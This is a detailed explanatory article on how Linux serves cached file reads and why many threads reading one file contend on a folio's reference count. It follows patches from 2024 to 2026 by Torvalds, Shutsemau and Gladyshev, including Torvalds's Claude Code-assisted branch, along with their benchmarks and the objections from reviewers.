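# Linus Torvalds's Claude Code patches for reading one cached file from many threads in Linux

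## How Linux reads a cached file, and why many readers slow each other down

In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, published eight patches to its kernel, the core program that manages a computer's memory, files and processors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, wrote the code under his direction. Torvalds put it in a branch of his own repository named `noref-filemap-read-with-llm`. Rudra (2026), in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI*, found no target release for the branch. The commit lets many threads read the same file without updating a shared counter. It is dated October 10 and titled "mm: read from the page cache without folio references", according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026).

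### The page cache, folios and their index

Fetching data from even a fast solid-state drive takes hundreds of times as long as fetching it from memory, so Linux keeps copies of recently used file data in memory, in the page cache. The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache* explains that ordinary reads and writes go through this cache, as do files that a program maps into its own address space. Databases that do their own caching can bypass it with the O_DIRECT flag. The first read of a file brings the data from the drive into the cache. Later reads only have to copy bytes from the kernel's memory to the program's, and the October patches concern these cached reads.

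Processors manage memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB. The kernel keeps a small record, typically 64 bytes, of how each physical page is being used. LWN.net's *On pages and folios* (2026) reports that these records take up 1.6% of memory, or 256 MiB on a machine with 16 GiB.

The page cache used to hold files one page at a time. In 2021 the kernel developer Matthew Wilcox noticed how much work the kernel did to find out whether a page was part of a larger group. He proposed the folio, which is one or more contiguous pages that the kernel handles as a unit. Linux 5.16 introduced folios at the beginning of 2022. A short file now fits in a single-page folio, while a long one may occupy a few large folios. Each folio, whatever its size, has one reference count, stored in the record of its first page.

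Every file has an index that maps each position in the file to the folio that holds it. Linux stores this index in an XArray, a tree that other kernel code can treat as a very long array with mostly empty slots. Suppose a program asks for the byte at position 1,000,000 in a file of a few megabytes, cached in one-page folios. With 4,096-byte pages, that is byte 576 of page 244, counting from zero. A tree node usually has 64 slots, and 244 is 3 × 64 + 52, so the kernel follows the pointer in slot 3 of the top node to a second node and finds the folio's address in slot 52. To evict the folio, the kernel function `page_cache_delete` overwrites that slot and then clears the folio's pointer back to its file.

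Evicted memory goes to the page allocator, the part of the kernel that hands out free pages. The allocator may then provide the page for another file, a program's private data or a network driver. If this happened while a thread was still copying from the page, the thread would get unrelated data instead of the file's contents.

The reference count, which is the number of users currently holding the folio, prevents this. On a one-page folio, the page cache adds one to the count, and each reading thread adds one while it copies. Whoever brings the count down to zero returns the pages to the allocator. The copy can take a while because part of the program's destination buffer may itself be on the drive. The thread then sleeps until the kernel has fetched that part, and its reference keeps the folio in place throughout.

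### RCU and the grace period

A folio's reference count protects it only once a reader has raised the count. Before that, the reader has to find the folio in a tree that other threads may be changing. Linux makes this search safe with read-copy-update, or RCU, a method that lets readers proceed without locks. A reader marks the beginning and end of its work, and between the two marks it may follow any pointer it finds, without writing to shared memory. Before freeing an object, a thread must unlink it so that no new reader can reach it, then wait for a grace period, which ends only after every reader that had already started has finished.

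For example, a reader starts at time zero and picks up a pointer to a node of the tree. One microsecond later, another thread unlinks that node so that it can free the memory. The reader still has the old pointer, but the node's contents haven't changed, so the reader continues normally. It finishes at three microseconds, after which the grace period can end and the second thread can free the node. If another reader had started at two microseconds, the grace period would not have to wait for it, because it could no longer find the node.

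In the simplest form of RCU, a reader may not sleep or give up its core between the two marks, so a core that has switched to another task cannot still be in the middle of an old read. Once every core has switched at least once since the grace period began, the grace period can end, and the kernel doesn't need to keep a list of readers. This tends to take milliseconds, thousands of times as long as a short read, and the memory sits unused during that time.

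The kernel delays freeing the index's nodes in this way, but not folios. When it evicts a folio, it returns the memory to the allocator immediately. That memory can be reallocated a microsecond later, even while a reader that found the folio in the index is still between its two marks. Torvalds (2025), in *Re: mm/filemap: Implement fast short reads*, wondered whether the kernel should delay freeing page cache memory too. The October 2026 patches do this.

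### A cached read, step by step

Because freed folios do not wait for a grace period, the existing way of reading has to allow for a folio that disappears halfway through a lookup. The kernel developer Kiryl Shutsemau described the procedure in a patch of October 2025, *mm/filemap: Implement fast short reads*. In slightly more detail, it runs like this:

1. The thread enters an RCU section, looks up the file position in the XArray and gets the address of a folio.
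2. It raises the folio's reference count by one, unless the count is zero.
3. It looks at the same slot of the index again. If the slot still leads to the same folio, the reference is good. If not, the thread drops the reference and starts over.
4. It copies the bytes to the program's buffer.
5. It lowers the count by one.

The condition in step 2 makes the step slower. A count of zero marks a folio that the kernel has freed or is about to free, and a plain "add one" instruction would turn that zero into a one, so the kernel has to use a compare-and-swap loop. It reads the count, say 3, and tells the processor to write 4 only if the value is still 3. If another core has changed the count, the write fails and the kernel tries again. A later patch series, *mm: improve folio refcount scalability*, targeted this loop.

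The condition also lets a thread that evicts memory shut readers out. In one indivisible step, that thread checks that the count is what it should be with no readers and, if so, sets it to zero. It then removes the folio from the index and frees it. *mm: speculative page references* (Piggin, 2008) works through the two possible orders of these changes to the count. If the reader raises the count first, the count is too high and the evicting thread leaves the folio alone. If the evicting thread sets the count to zero first, the reader reads zero, retries, and finds the slot empty.

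Step 3 handles the remaining case, in which the reader pauses between finding the folio and raising its count. During that pause, the kernel can finish evicting the folio and give the page to a new owner, so the count is nonzero again.

| What happens | Count of the page |
|---|---|
| A reader finds the folio in the index | 1 |
| Another thread sets the count to zero, removes the folio from the index and frees it | 0 |
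| The allocator gives the page to a network driver | 1 |
| The reader raises the count, which succeeds because it is not zero | 2 |
| The reader checks the index again and finds the folio gone | 2 |
| The reader drops its reference and starts over | 1 |

For a moment the reader holds a reference to memory unrelated to its file. This is called a speculative reference because the reader takes it before checking that the page is still the right one. If the reader didn't check the index a second time, it would copy the network driver's data into the program's buffer. If the kernel has meanwhile put the same page back at the same position in the same file, the check correctly passes.

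The stray reference is harmless only if the record containing the count stays in place when the page changes owners, and if all parts of the kernel count references in the same way. The record does stay in place, because the kernel keeps one for every physical page. Consistent counting matters because the new owner may drop its reference while the reader still holds one. The reader then has the last reference and must free the page, whatever it was used for.

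Piggin found that stray references could also affect code unrelated to files. The driver for Cassini network cards reused a buffer page only if nobody else held a reference to it. A stray reference could occasionally raise the count and make the driver skip a page that was free. Piggin judged this too rare to matter and added a comment to the driver. In the same commit, he warned that the reference count of any newly allocated page is unstable until an RCU grace period has passed.

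### The lock that disappeared in 2008

Before Piggin's work, a reader locked the file's index during the lookup so that nothing could evict a folio between steps 1 and 2. Each file had its own lock, but many processors could be using the same file. Corbet (2008), in *The lockless page cache*, gave shared libraries as an example. To take a lock, a processor has to write to it, which requires fetching the small block of memory that contains it. The locks of popular files therefore moved back and forth between processors, which slowed them considerably even when none had to wait for a lock. Splitting each lock into several would only have created more blocks to move between processors.

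Piggin solved this by letting the wrong count go up occasionally and checking afterwards. His June 2008 patch submission, *speculative page references, lockless pagecache, lockless gup*, reported that a single-threaded lookup fell from 143 clock cycles to 61 on an Intel Core 2 processor, and from 275 to 125 on a PowerPC 970. For many processors using one file, he cited an older demonstration on a 64-processor Altix machine, where the throughput of page faults (accesses to mapped memory that the kernel must resolve) had risen 250-fold. Two commits of July 25, 2008 added the scheme to the kernel. The first introduced the speculative reference, and the second, *mm: lockless pagecache*, used it to look up pages without the file's lock.

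The function was originally called `page_cache_get_speculative`. When folios arrived, Wilcox's *mm: Add folio_try_get_rcu()* added an equivalent, with new documentation because developers seemed unsure when to use it and when to use a similar function. The usual name is now `folio_try_get`, which Torvalds thinks is worse. In most of the kernel's RCU code, an object that a reader has managed to take a reference to is the right object. Here it may not be, and the word "speculative" made that clearer. In October 2025 he went through the callers and reported, in a second message in the same thread, that some did not seem to check the folio afterwards. One function appeared to treat the successful reference itself as proof that the folio was valid. In June 2026, in a reply about a proposal to reduce the overhead of the reference count, he was still explaining that a reader must take the reference,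 look the folio up again, and release the reference if the folio is no longer valid.

### One counter, many cores

The lock was gone, but each read still changed the reference count twice. Everything Corbet wrote about memory that holds a lock also applies to memory that holds a counter.

Each processor core has its own small, fast cache, and data moves between cores and main memory in cache lines, which are 64-byte blocks on ordinary x86 machines. Any number of cores can keep a copy of the same line as long as they only read it. A core that writes needs the line to itself, so the hardware first invalidates all the other copies. Raising or lowering a reference count also needs the line to itself, because it is an atomic operation, an instruction that changes a value in one indivisible step.

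When eight threads on different cores each read 16 bytes from the same page, nobody changes those bytes, so each core soon has its own copy, and copying them takes a handful of instructions. But each read also increments and then decrements the same count, and a core must fetch the cache line that holds the count before changing it. The line moves from core to core, and by the time the first core has to lower the count again, the line is in another core's cache. Each transfer takes tens of nanoseconds or more, which is longer than copying the 16 bytes. The compare-and-swap loop makes the delay worse because an attempt can fail and need repeating. The layout of the record also makes it worse. The record is usually the same length as a cache line, so the flags that a reader checks, such as the one that marks the data as up to date, move between cores with the count.

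This is called cache line contention. Under these conditions, extra threads add little throughput because the line can be in only one core's cache at a time. Linuxiac reports that, with the old code, one thread on Torvalds's laptop managed about 8 million such reads per second, and eight threads together managed about 10 million.

Threads that read different files do not have this problem. Their folios have separate records, so each core can keep the line that holds its counter in its own cache and update the counter there. The atomic operations still take some time, but no core has to wait for a line to arrive from another core.

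Shutsemau measured the difference with 16 threads, on the unpatched kernel, using files of 4 KiB that fit on a single page. He gave the results as megabytes per second. Dividing by the size of each read turns them into numbers of reads, and a pattern appears:

| Bytes per read | All threads on one file (million reads/s) | Threads on different files (million reads/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 28.9 |
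| 32 | 11.5 | 29.0 |
| 256 | 11.5 | 28.7 |
| 1,024 | 11.0 | 27.7 |
| 4,096 | 11.2 | 26.6 |

Sixteen threads reading one page complete about 11 million reads per second whether each read copies one byte or the whole page, so nearly all of the time goes into the fixed overhead of a read. For one-byte reads, that overhead is about 1.4 microseconds per read when the threads share a file and 0.55 when they read separate files. When Shutsemau's patch let short reads skip the counter, the two times were equal, so the extra 0.8 microseconds almost certainly came from the counter.

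With 1 MiB files, reading a shared file was almost as fast as reading separate ones even without the patch, at 27.7 million one-byte reads per second compared with 28.7 million. A file of that size covers 256 pages, so the threads were presumably spread over many folios and seldom updated the same counter at the same time. The full slowdown occurs only when many threads read the same small part of a file.

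### Who runs into it

Those conditions are narrow, and kernel developers have disagreed about whether anyone meets them outside a benchmark. *Measuring and improving buffered I/O* (Edge, 2024) reports that at a Linux summit in 2024, the developer Ted Ts'o said he knew of no real application that needed to make random 64-byte reads. Wilcox replied that the problem came from an actual customer. The article called this customer large, but Wilcox wrote in the comments that it was neither large nor his own, though it did notice the overhead of raising and lowering the count. It used x86 machines with 4 KiB pages. He added that the 64 KiB pages on some Arm and Power systems would make the problem worse, because more readers would share each counter. By the same reasoning, large folios should too, though he did not say so there.

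Wilcox named neither the customer nor the application, so the best evidence of a real workload is secondhand. Torvalds himself had doubts at first. In February 2024 he tested an early patch on a 32-core machine by running 64 threads that repeatedly read the same 64 bytes. In a message that Wilcox (2024) quotes in *Re: Measuring limits and enhancing buffered IO*, Torvalds reported that the function that looks up the folios had not ranked very high in the kernel's profile to begin with, and that he was not convinced the patch made a difference. However, he had not measured throughput.

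Everyday work seems to gain little from faster reads. With Shutsemau's patch, compiling the kernel took 60.6 seconds instead of 61.3, an improvement of just over 1%. In April 2026, Wilcox pointed out that the count can only be the bottleneck if the reads are small (quoted in Hildenbrand 2026, *Re: mm: implement page refcount locking via dedicated bit*). Torvalds, though, had already come to think by October 2025 that this case was worth some trouble. He wrote that a threefold gain on something known to affect at least one real customer was not a niche.

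## 2024 and 2025: proposals to copy the data first and check it afterwards

In February 2024 the kernel developer Luis Chamberlain asked other developers how fast the page cache could be. Chamberlain (2024), in *[LSF/MM/BPF TOPIC] Measuring limits and enhancing buffered IO*, was worried about writes because a test machine wrote about 86 GiB per second when programs bypassed the cache and about 7 GiB per second when they went through it. On February 25, Wilcox wrote that nobody had yet optimised random 64-byte reads, and that their bottleneck was the atomic operation on the page's reference count.

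### Wilcox's report and Torvalds's first patch

Wilcox described a way to read a cached page without changing its reference count. The kernel finds the page in the index, copies the bytes to a temporary buffer, and checks the index again. If the same page is still there, the kernel passes the bytes to the program.

He also explained how this could fail. After the first lookup, the kernel might free the page and reuse it for its own data, which the reader then copies. If the kernel frees the page again and happens to put it back at the same position in the same file, the second lookup finds the same page, so the check passes and the program receives the kernel's data. The existing scheme avoids this because it copies only after the check. Wilcox thought a reader that copied before the check would need something like a sequence count, a number that goes up with every change, to distinguish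 a page that had stayed in place from one that had left and come back.

Torvalds's answer began "Please stop the cray-cray." He argued that normal use does not involve many processors repeatedly accessing the same cached page, so the cache line holding the count does not keep moving between them. He also distrusted the profiles that attributed the delay to the count. An x86 processor works on many instructions at once but must finish the earlier ones when it reaches an atomic one, so a profiler attributes time spent on nearby instructions to the atomic one. He expected a second copy to take longer than the atomic operations, except in an artificial benchmark that reads a single byte in a loop.

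Wilcox replied that the problem came from a real customer. As he remembered it, the customer's system wrote millions of 64-byte log entries per second and occasionally reread one from the last few seconds, which was still in the page cache. The customer had added the two-lookup scheme to its own kernel and seen a speedup, though Wilcox gave no figures. Torvalds still doubted that the page cache could be the cause. Threads that write to one file take turns holding the file's lock, and he expected the lock to slow them down more than the count did.

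That argument was about writes, however. The next day Torvalds went through the code for reading and found no lock, only the two atomic operations on the count, but he estimated that the overhead of entering the kernel was orders of magnitude larger than both, particularly with the protections against attacks such as Spectre. Wilcox conceded part of this, since the customer's measurements dated from before those protections. The customer would probably switch them off on a closed appliance, but that made the case even more special.

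A few hours later Torvalds wrote a patch anyway, because the question had kept bothering him. The function that performs cached reads already reserves space on the stack, where functions keep temporary variables, for a list of the folios it finds. Torvalds said this space was 128 bytes. A short read could use it as a buffer before the function needed it for the list. The new code looked up the folio in an RCU section, copied the bytes, and then checked that the index still led to the same folio. The old code still handled any read that crossed a page boundary.

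Torvalds called the result "TOTALLY UNTESTED CRAP" and reported an hour later that a kernel with the patch had booted. The patch had no sequence count, so it would still miss the coincidence Wilcox had described. Torvalds admitted this was technically wrong but doubted it was worth worrying about in practice. He also thought the code needed a memory barrier, an instruction that stops the processor from reordering its memory accesses. He left the patch to anyone who cared enough to finish it.

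The tests that followed were inconclusive. Kent Overstreet, who wrote the bcachefs file system, reported a gain of roughly 25%, from 16.7 to 21.4 million reads per second, and Edge repeated the percentage in his summit report. But Overstreet had described a test with random 4 KiB reads, and Wilcox (2024) pointed out in the same thread that the patch affected only reads of 128 bytes or less. If the reads were 4 KiB long, the gain came from something else. In May, Chamberlain ran a suite of file system tests on the patched kernel and found two failures, one of which occurred in about half of the runs. Torvalds could not see how his change would cause either failure. Edge reported that Torvalds had no interest in pursuing the patch.

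### Shutsemau's sequence counter

On October 17, 2025, Shutsemau posted a patch with the counter Wilcox had asked for, and named Torvalds as co-developer. The patch adds about 130 lines to the kernel and one field, `i_pages_delete_seqcnt`, to the mapping, the structure that connects a file with its index of cached folios.

A thread that removes a folio from the cache adds one to this counter before it changes the index and one more afterwards, so an odd number means a removal is in progress. The counter changes only when a folio leaves the cache, so between removals all cores can read it without contention.

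A read now goes like this:

1. If the program wants more than 1,024 bytes, the thread uses the ordinary path.
2. The thread enters an RCU section and notes the counter. If the number is odd, it gives up.
3. It looks up the folio in the index. It gives up if the folio is missing or its data is not up to date. It also gives up if the kernel would have extra work to do, such as fetching more of the file in advance or marking the folio as recently used.
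4. It compares the position with the current length of the file and shortens the read if the file ends sooner.
5. It copies the bytes to a buffer on its own stack.
6. It reads the counter again and gives up if the number has changed.
7. It leaves the RCU section and copies the bytes from the buffer to the program.

A thread that gives up starts over on the ordinary path, which takes a reference and can handle every case. The last step comes after the RCU section because the thread may have to sleep while copying to the program's memory.

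The patch description lists the lookup before the first reading of the counter, but the code reads the counter first. If the lookup came first, another thread could remove the folio between the two steps. Both counter readings would then match, and the reader would accept a copy of whatever the page held by then.

Suppose that the counter stands at 40 and a program asks for 64 bytes:

| Reader | Other threads | Counter |
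|---|---|---|
| Notes the counter, finds the folio | | 40 |
| | A thread begins to remove the folio | 41 |
| | It clears the slot in the index and frees the page | 42 |
| | Another program gets the page and stores a password in it | 42 |
| Copies 64 bytes, password included, to its buffer | | 42 |
| Reads the counter again, sees 42 instead of 40, drops the copy | | 42 |
| Starts over on the ordinary path and finds the slot empty | | 42 |

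The password reaches the kernel's stack but not the program that was reading the file. Wilcox's coincidence no longer matters either, because the counter stays at 42 even if the page returns to its old slot. Keeping one counter for the whole file has a small drawback. If the kernel removes an unrelated folio elsewhere in the file while a reader is copying, the reader has to start over unnecessarily.

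Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management code, asked whether the reader could skip the buffer and copy straight to the program. Torvalds had evidently tried it. He wrote that everything booted and the profiles looked beautiful, but it was still wrong. If another program shortens the file during the copy, a read might return 5 bytes after overwriting 64, including 59 that the program might still have needed. More seriously, the password in the example would be copied into the program's memory before the kernel detected the problem, and overwriting it afterwards would be too late. He added that the kernel could avoid this second problem if it always waited for a grace period before releasing page cache memory.

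The size of the buffer also caused some argument. An automatic build test showed that the new function used up to 1,096 bytes of stack, above the 1,024-byte limit at which the compiler warns. Torvalds suggested a buffer of 768 bytes. Shutsemau preferred to switch the warning off for this function, partly because a smaller buffer would have invalidated benchmarks that had taken a while to run. Morton bet that about 100 bytes would cover the great majority of reads and asked for a histogram.

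### What the patch gained

Those benchmarks were the ones with 16 threads, on the same 4 KiB file or on separate ones. Converted to millions of reads per second, the results for the shared file are:

| Bytes per read | Shared file, unpatched | Shared file, patched | Change | Change with separate files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 31.9 | 2.8 times | +10% |
| 32 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 2.8 times | +11% |
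| 256 | 11.5 | 31.3 | 2.7 times | +9% |
| 1,024 | 11.0 | 30.0 | 2.7 times | +8% |
| 4,096 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 1.1 times | −2% |

The bottom row serves as a control, because a read of 4,096 bytes is too long for the new path. Most of the gain disappears there. The remaining 11% must have another cause, and some of it may be chance, since the results varied by about 4% from run to run.

With separate files, cores don't compete for the same counter, so the last column shows roughly how long the atomic operations themselves take, which is about 0.05 of the 0.55 microseconds. On the shared file, waiting for the cache line took longer than the rest of the read combined, including the entry into the kernel, which Torvalds had expected to take most of the time.

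His other expectation, that a second copy would take more time than it saved, did not hold in this test either. With separate files, going from 1 byte to 1,024 bytes added about 24 nanoseconds per read on the unpatched kernel and 31 on the patched one, so copying the extra kilobyte a second time took less than 10 nanoseconds. But threads that only read one small cached file are close to the kind of benchmark he had complained about in 2024. When the files were 1 MiB long and the threads rarely read the same folio at once, one-byte reads from a shared file sped up by 15%, and reads of 4 KiB or more showed no clear change.

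### Objections from the file system side

The first long dispute was about file contents that change during a read. On October 21 Dave Chinner, a longtime developer of the XFS file system, asked about hole punching, in which a program deletes a range in the middle of a file, which then reads as zeros. The kernel removes any folio that the hole covers entirely, and this changes the counter. But if the hole covers only half of a folio, the kernel writes zeros over that half and keeps the folio, so the counter doesn't change. A reader copying at that moment can get a mixture of old bytes and zeros and can't detect it from the counter.

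Torvalds answered that ordinary reads have the same gap, since a reference keeps a folio in place but does not stop anyone from changing its contents. Chinner agreed but did not think this a good defence, replying that "Reading corrupt data faster is still reading corrupt data". XFS avoids the problem by making reads wait for a lock while such an operation is running, but ext4 and Btrfs do not. Torvalds considered the documented guarantee a "bedtime story" that would make reads far too slow if honoured. Chinner disputed the slowdown, citing benchmarks in which XFS was 27% faster overall than the other two. Jan Kara, another file system developer, confirmed that programs on ext4 could already see such mixtures and had come to tolerate them.

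So Chinner had found a weakness in the page cache that the patch neither caused nor made worse. His more general complaint, which was harder to dismiss, was that every extra path through the reading code adds more races that developers must consider whenever they change how files shrink or move. He asked whether a niche workload justified that.

### What a reader might touch

A reader checks the sequence counter after the copy to find out whether the data may be wrong. That is enough only if copying the wrong data does no damage, and on October 22 Pedro Falcato described a case in which it would. The kernel normally reaches all physical memory through the direct map, one large region of its address space. Some features remove pages from this map, including secretmem, which hides a program's secrets even from the rest of the kernel. If a freed page is reused for secretmem while a reader is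 still copying from it, its address is no longer mapped and the copy causes a fault inside the kernel.

Torvalds asked why the counter did not catch this. Falcato explained that the reader would fault before checking it. The kernel has a special copy function that survives such faults, and Shutsemau accepted that the patch needed it.

Later that day the memory management developer David Hildenbrand raised a broader problem. The functions that the patch used to find the data were written for callers that hold a reference. If the caller doesn't hold one, the folio can split, merge with others or get a new owner during the calculation. The kernel may then use the wrong folio size and compute an address unrelated to the file. Hildenbrand worried that the address might belong to protected memory or even to a device's registers, where a read can change what the device does.

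Shutsemau had never seen part of the direct map turn into device registers, and Hildenbrand was not certain that it could happen. But Hildenbrand gave other examples of pages that are unsafe to read. A virtual machine can hand unused pages back to its host through a balloon driver, after which it must not read them. Hardware can also report a page as faulty, after which nothing should touch it. Hildenbrand suggested checking for such pages before copying. Shutsemau replied that this would not work because a page without a reference can change between the check and the copy. The special copy function suppresses faults, but nothing protects the kernel from any other side effect of reading. Hildenbrand agreed.

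Hildenbrand also could find only one existing kernel function that reads stray memory similarly. It fetches a whole word at a time and can read past the end of its data, and he wished the kernel could get rid of it.

### The argument about basic assumptions

On October 27 Hugh Dickins, another memory management developer, found a case that the counter missed. The kernel sometimes migrates a folio, moving its contents to different physical memory and updating the index to point there. Migration does not go through `page_cache_delete`, the only function in which the patch changes the counter. It briefly sets the folio's reference count to zero to keep readers away, as eviction does. A reader that doesn't check the reference count would not detect the migration.

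In the password example, the reader reads 40 from the counter and finds the old page. Migration then replaces that page in the index and frees it, another program stores its password there, and the reader copies the password. The counter is still 40, so the reader passes the password on to its own program.

Shutsemau could have fixed this by having migration change the counter as well. But Dickins pointed out that somebody would also have to check every other place where the kernel sets a count to zero to shut out new readers, a method developers had been able to rely on since the 2008 scheme. The patch, he wrote, "makes a fundamental change to speculative page cache assumptions", and he agreed with Chinner about the mental effort it would demand.

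Torvalds was surprised that people found this scary. He thought the speculative references on the ordinary path were much more subtle than copying first and checking afterwards. He suspected that Dickins was comfortable with them only because the code had worked that way for so long.

Hildenbrand pointed out that the existing code reads a page's contents only after confirming that it is the right page and making sure that it will stay. If the existing code reaches the wrong page, it changes only the count in that page's record, whereas the new code would read the page itself, which was unsafe in the examples he and Falcato had given. Torvalds's comparison was a good answer to the complaint that the new code was too subtle, since the old code is subtle too, but it did not address unsafe memory.

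### Waiting before memory is used again

In the same message, Torvalds wondered whether the kernel should wait for an RCU grace period before freeing page cache memory. Hildenbrand replied within minutes that he would feel safer if readers could be sure nobody had reused the folio in the meantime, and asked to postpone the optimisation until the kernel freed folios under RCU.

Delaying the freeing of pages would remove most of the dangers the reviewers had found. While a reader is in its RCU section, the page could not go to another program, to secretmem or to a balloon driver, because it would not yet be free. After a migration, the reader would copy from the old page, which would still hold the file's data. The reader would no longer need the buffer to protect other programs' secrets. But a folio can split without being freed, so the reader would still have to handle splits, and hole punching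 would be as much of a problem as before.

The idea predates this dispute. On February 26, 2024, before writing the first patch, Torvalds remarked that a reader could copy data directly to the program without taking a reference if the kernel released page cache memory through RCU, which delays the release until existing readers finish. The copy could not sleep. He thought the delay might be a good idea in general, and that the main worry would be machines running low on memory. The patches of October 2026 follow this plan.

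Wilcox had considered the same thing earlier and rejected it. Programs' own data and cached files take up most of a machine's memory, and he felt that having so much of it waiting for reuse was too risky. He briefly imagined a compromise in which only the process that had owned a page could get it back before the grace period ended, so that a reader could see only its own data. He doubted this would be worth the effort.

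Overstreet thought the risk was manageable if the kernel tracked how much memory was waiting and could speed up RCU when memory ran short. Paul McKenney, who maintains RCU, said the kernel could shorten grace periods in an emergency by spending more processor time on them, but could do nothing about a long-running reader. On an idle system, a grace period usually took a few tens of milliseconds. Chinner had never seen memory waiting for RCU cause a shortage, at least with the smaller objects that the kernel already freed this way. He and McKenney both wanted measurements before anyone changed RCU, and McKenney proposed delaying the frees to see whether the machine ran out of memory.

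In October 2025 Torvalds still said only that the delay might be interesting to look into, and he did not think short reads were necessarily the reason to do it. He also said he would not push Shutsemau's patch very hard, and it does not seem to have reached mainline. In April 2026, developers were discussing a proposal by Ilya Gladyshev to keep the reference count but reduce the overhead of raising it. Wilcox linked to the original posting of Shutsemau's patch and asked whether they had looked at it. Gladyshev's proposal was presented as an alternative to the earlier attempts to avoid the count.

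## December 2025 to June 2026: making the reference count cheaper

Ilya Gladyshev's proposal kept the reference count and changed how a reader raises it. On December 19, 2025, two months after Shutsemau's patch, Gladyshev (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 0/2] mm* argued that the compare-and-swap loop slowed readers down. By late June 2026, he and a co-developer, Ivan Gorbunov, had reached version 5 of the proposal.

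### A separate bit for frozen pages

According to Torvalds, the existing loop is slow on a busy page probably because a core has to request the same cache line twice. The initial read fetches a copy that several cores can share, but the compare-and-swap needs the line exclusively. Another core may change the count in between.

A plain atomic addition requests the cache line once and cannot fail. The kernel could not use one because a reference count of zero marked a page as frozen (closed to new readers), and the addition would have overwritten that zero.

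Gladyshev moved the mark to a bit of its own. The count is a signed 32-bit number, and setting its top bit makes it negative. In version 4 of the code, Gladyshev (2026), in *[PATCH v4 2/2] mm*, gave the values these meanings:

| Count | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | The page has users |
| 0 | The last user has just let go, and the page is about to be frozen |
| Negative | The page is frozen |

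A reader now adds one to the reference count first, then checks the top bit of the result. If the bit is clear, the reader has its reference. If it is set, the attempt has failed and left the count one too high. This does no harm, because the lower bits of a frozen count have no meaning and the next allocation overwrites the whole number with 1.

Freeing a page now takes two steps. The last user lowers the count to zero, then uses a compare-and-swap to replace the zero with the frozen value. If a reader has raised the count to 1 in between, the swap fails and the page stays in use until that reader drops its reference. The kernel can't set the frozen value without comparing first, because it could then free a page just after a reader had taken a valid reference to it.

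A frozen count starts at −2,147,483,648, so about two billion failed attempts could in theory bring it back to zero, and readers could then take a frozen page. The first version tried once to reset the count after each failure. In a reply to Gladyshev, Shutsemau pointed out that the kernel adds much more than one at a time when it pins a page, so fewer failures would be needed to reach zero. The version of February 26, 2026, *[PATCH 0/1] mm*, keeps trying to reset the count once it is halfway to zero.

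### What the benchmark showed

In the benchmark, each thread repeatedly reads the first 64 bytes of the same file. The file is on tmpfs, a file system that keeps its files in memory. Gladyshev ran the test on Linux 6.15 on two servers. One had two Intel Xeon processors with 24 cores in total, and the other had two AMD EPYC processors with 192 cores that could run 384 threads at once. These are some of his results, with the reads of all threads added together:

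| Server | Threads | Unpatched (million reads/s) | Patched (million reads/s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon | 1 | 1.34 | 1.34 | +0.1% |
| Xeon | 5 | 5.28 | 6.11 | +15.7% |
| Xeon | 12 | 6.48 | 8.14 | +25.5% |
| Xeon | 14 | 3.15 | 4.25 | +35.0% |
| Xeon | 24 | 2.33 | 4.53 | +94.7% |
| EPYC | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | +0.4% |
| EPYC | 5 | 4.29 | 4.68 | +9.2% |
| EPYC | 10 | 1.70 | 1.90 | +12.1% |
| EPYC | 97 | 1.62 | 2.05 | +26.9% |
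| EPYC | 353 | 0.77 | 1.35 | +74.7% |

A single thread gains almost nothing, since no other core competes for the cache line. The gain is largest when the threads are spread over both processors of a server and the line has to move between them.

But adding threads can still reduce the total number of reads completed. On the patched EPYC server, 353 threads completed only 25% more reads than one thread, and less than a third as many as five threads. Each read still changes the count twice. With 24 threads, the patched Xeon server completed one read every 221 nanoseconds, or one change to the count about every 110 nanoseconds. That is a plausible time for moving a cache line between two processors. So the patch removes the extra request and the retries, but a reader still has to take the line from whichever core used it last. Shutsemau's patch avoided this for short reads, which did not write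 to the count.

Gladyshev himself called the benchmark synthetic. He also never updated the figures, so the cover letter of version 5 repeats those from December, although the code had changed several times.

### Torvalds's simpler alternative

Morton thought the new approach looked far simpler than Shutsemau's "ill-fated" patch. Torvalds noted that the new approach was completely different, because it removed no atomic operations and added one when a page is freed. If the only problem was that a core requested the line twice, he thought the kernel could more easily skip the initial read and guess that the count was 1, as it is when only the page cache holds a one-page folio. The first compare-and-swap would then fetch the line exclusively. If the guess was wrong, the compare-and-swap would return the true value, and the core could try again while it still had the line.

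Falcato compared the three methods with a small program in which every thread did nothing but raise the same counter. On a laptop with an AMD Ryzen 7 processor, one increment took this long:

| Threads | Plain addition | Read, then compare-and-swap | Guess 1, then compare-and-swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 ns | 3.1 ns | 3.0 ns |
| 4 | 42 ns | 51 ns | 56 ns |
| 8 | 85 ns | 112 ns | 140 ns |
| 16 | 226 ns | 679 ns | 789 ns |

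With several threads, guessing was slower than the loop it was meant to improve. When many threads are reading the same page, some of them already hold references, so the count is usually above 1 and the first attempt only adds traffic. Falcato also tested a 160-core Intel server, where the results varied more. With 128 threads on that server, the existing loop was faster than plain addition, which he took to be a fluke. He added that "neither solution scales in any way". On the laptop, a plain addition took about 80 times as long with 16 threads as with one.

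Torvalds was surprised at how badly compare-and-swap performed and gave up his alternative. On March 4, after a few days' thought, he called the extra bit the right solution and formally approved the series.

### Pages whose count was already zero

Torvalds also asked Gladyshev to verify that a freed page kept its frozen bit until the next allocation set the count to 1. If anything set the count back to zero before that, a late reader could take a reference to the free page, then free the page a second time when it dropped that reference.

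Hildenbrand liked the idea in general but found a problem of this kind. Readers had never been able to take a page with a count of zero, so some kernel code protected pages from readers simply by setting the count to zero or relying on newly cleared memory. With the patch, readers could take those pages. His examples included pages that the kernel hands to the allocator for the first time, and all pages after the first in a larger allocation.

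Gladyshev replied that a reader could do damage only if it still had an old pointer to the page, so new pages were safe and a zero was dangerous only if it was written after a page was freed and before it was next allocated. Even so, the next version, Gorbunov (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/2] mm*, changed how frozen pages get their initial value and added debug checks for code that changes a frozen page's count.

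The patch changed two files in February, and by version 5 the series changed twelve. One was the virtio-mem driver, which adds memory to a running virtual machine and removes it. The driver unfroze a page by adding one to its count, which worked as long as a frozen count was zero. With the new bit, adding one would have left the page frozen. Gladyshev (2026), in *[PATCH v5 0/2] mm*, made the driver set the count to 1 instead.

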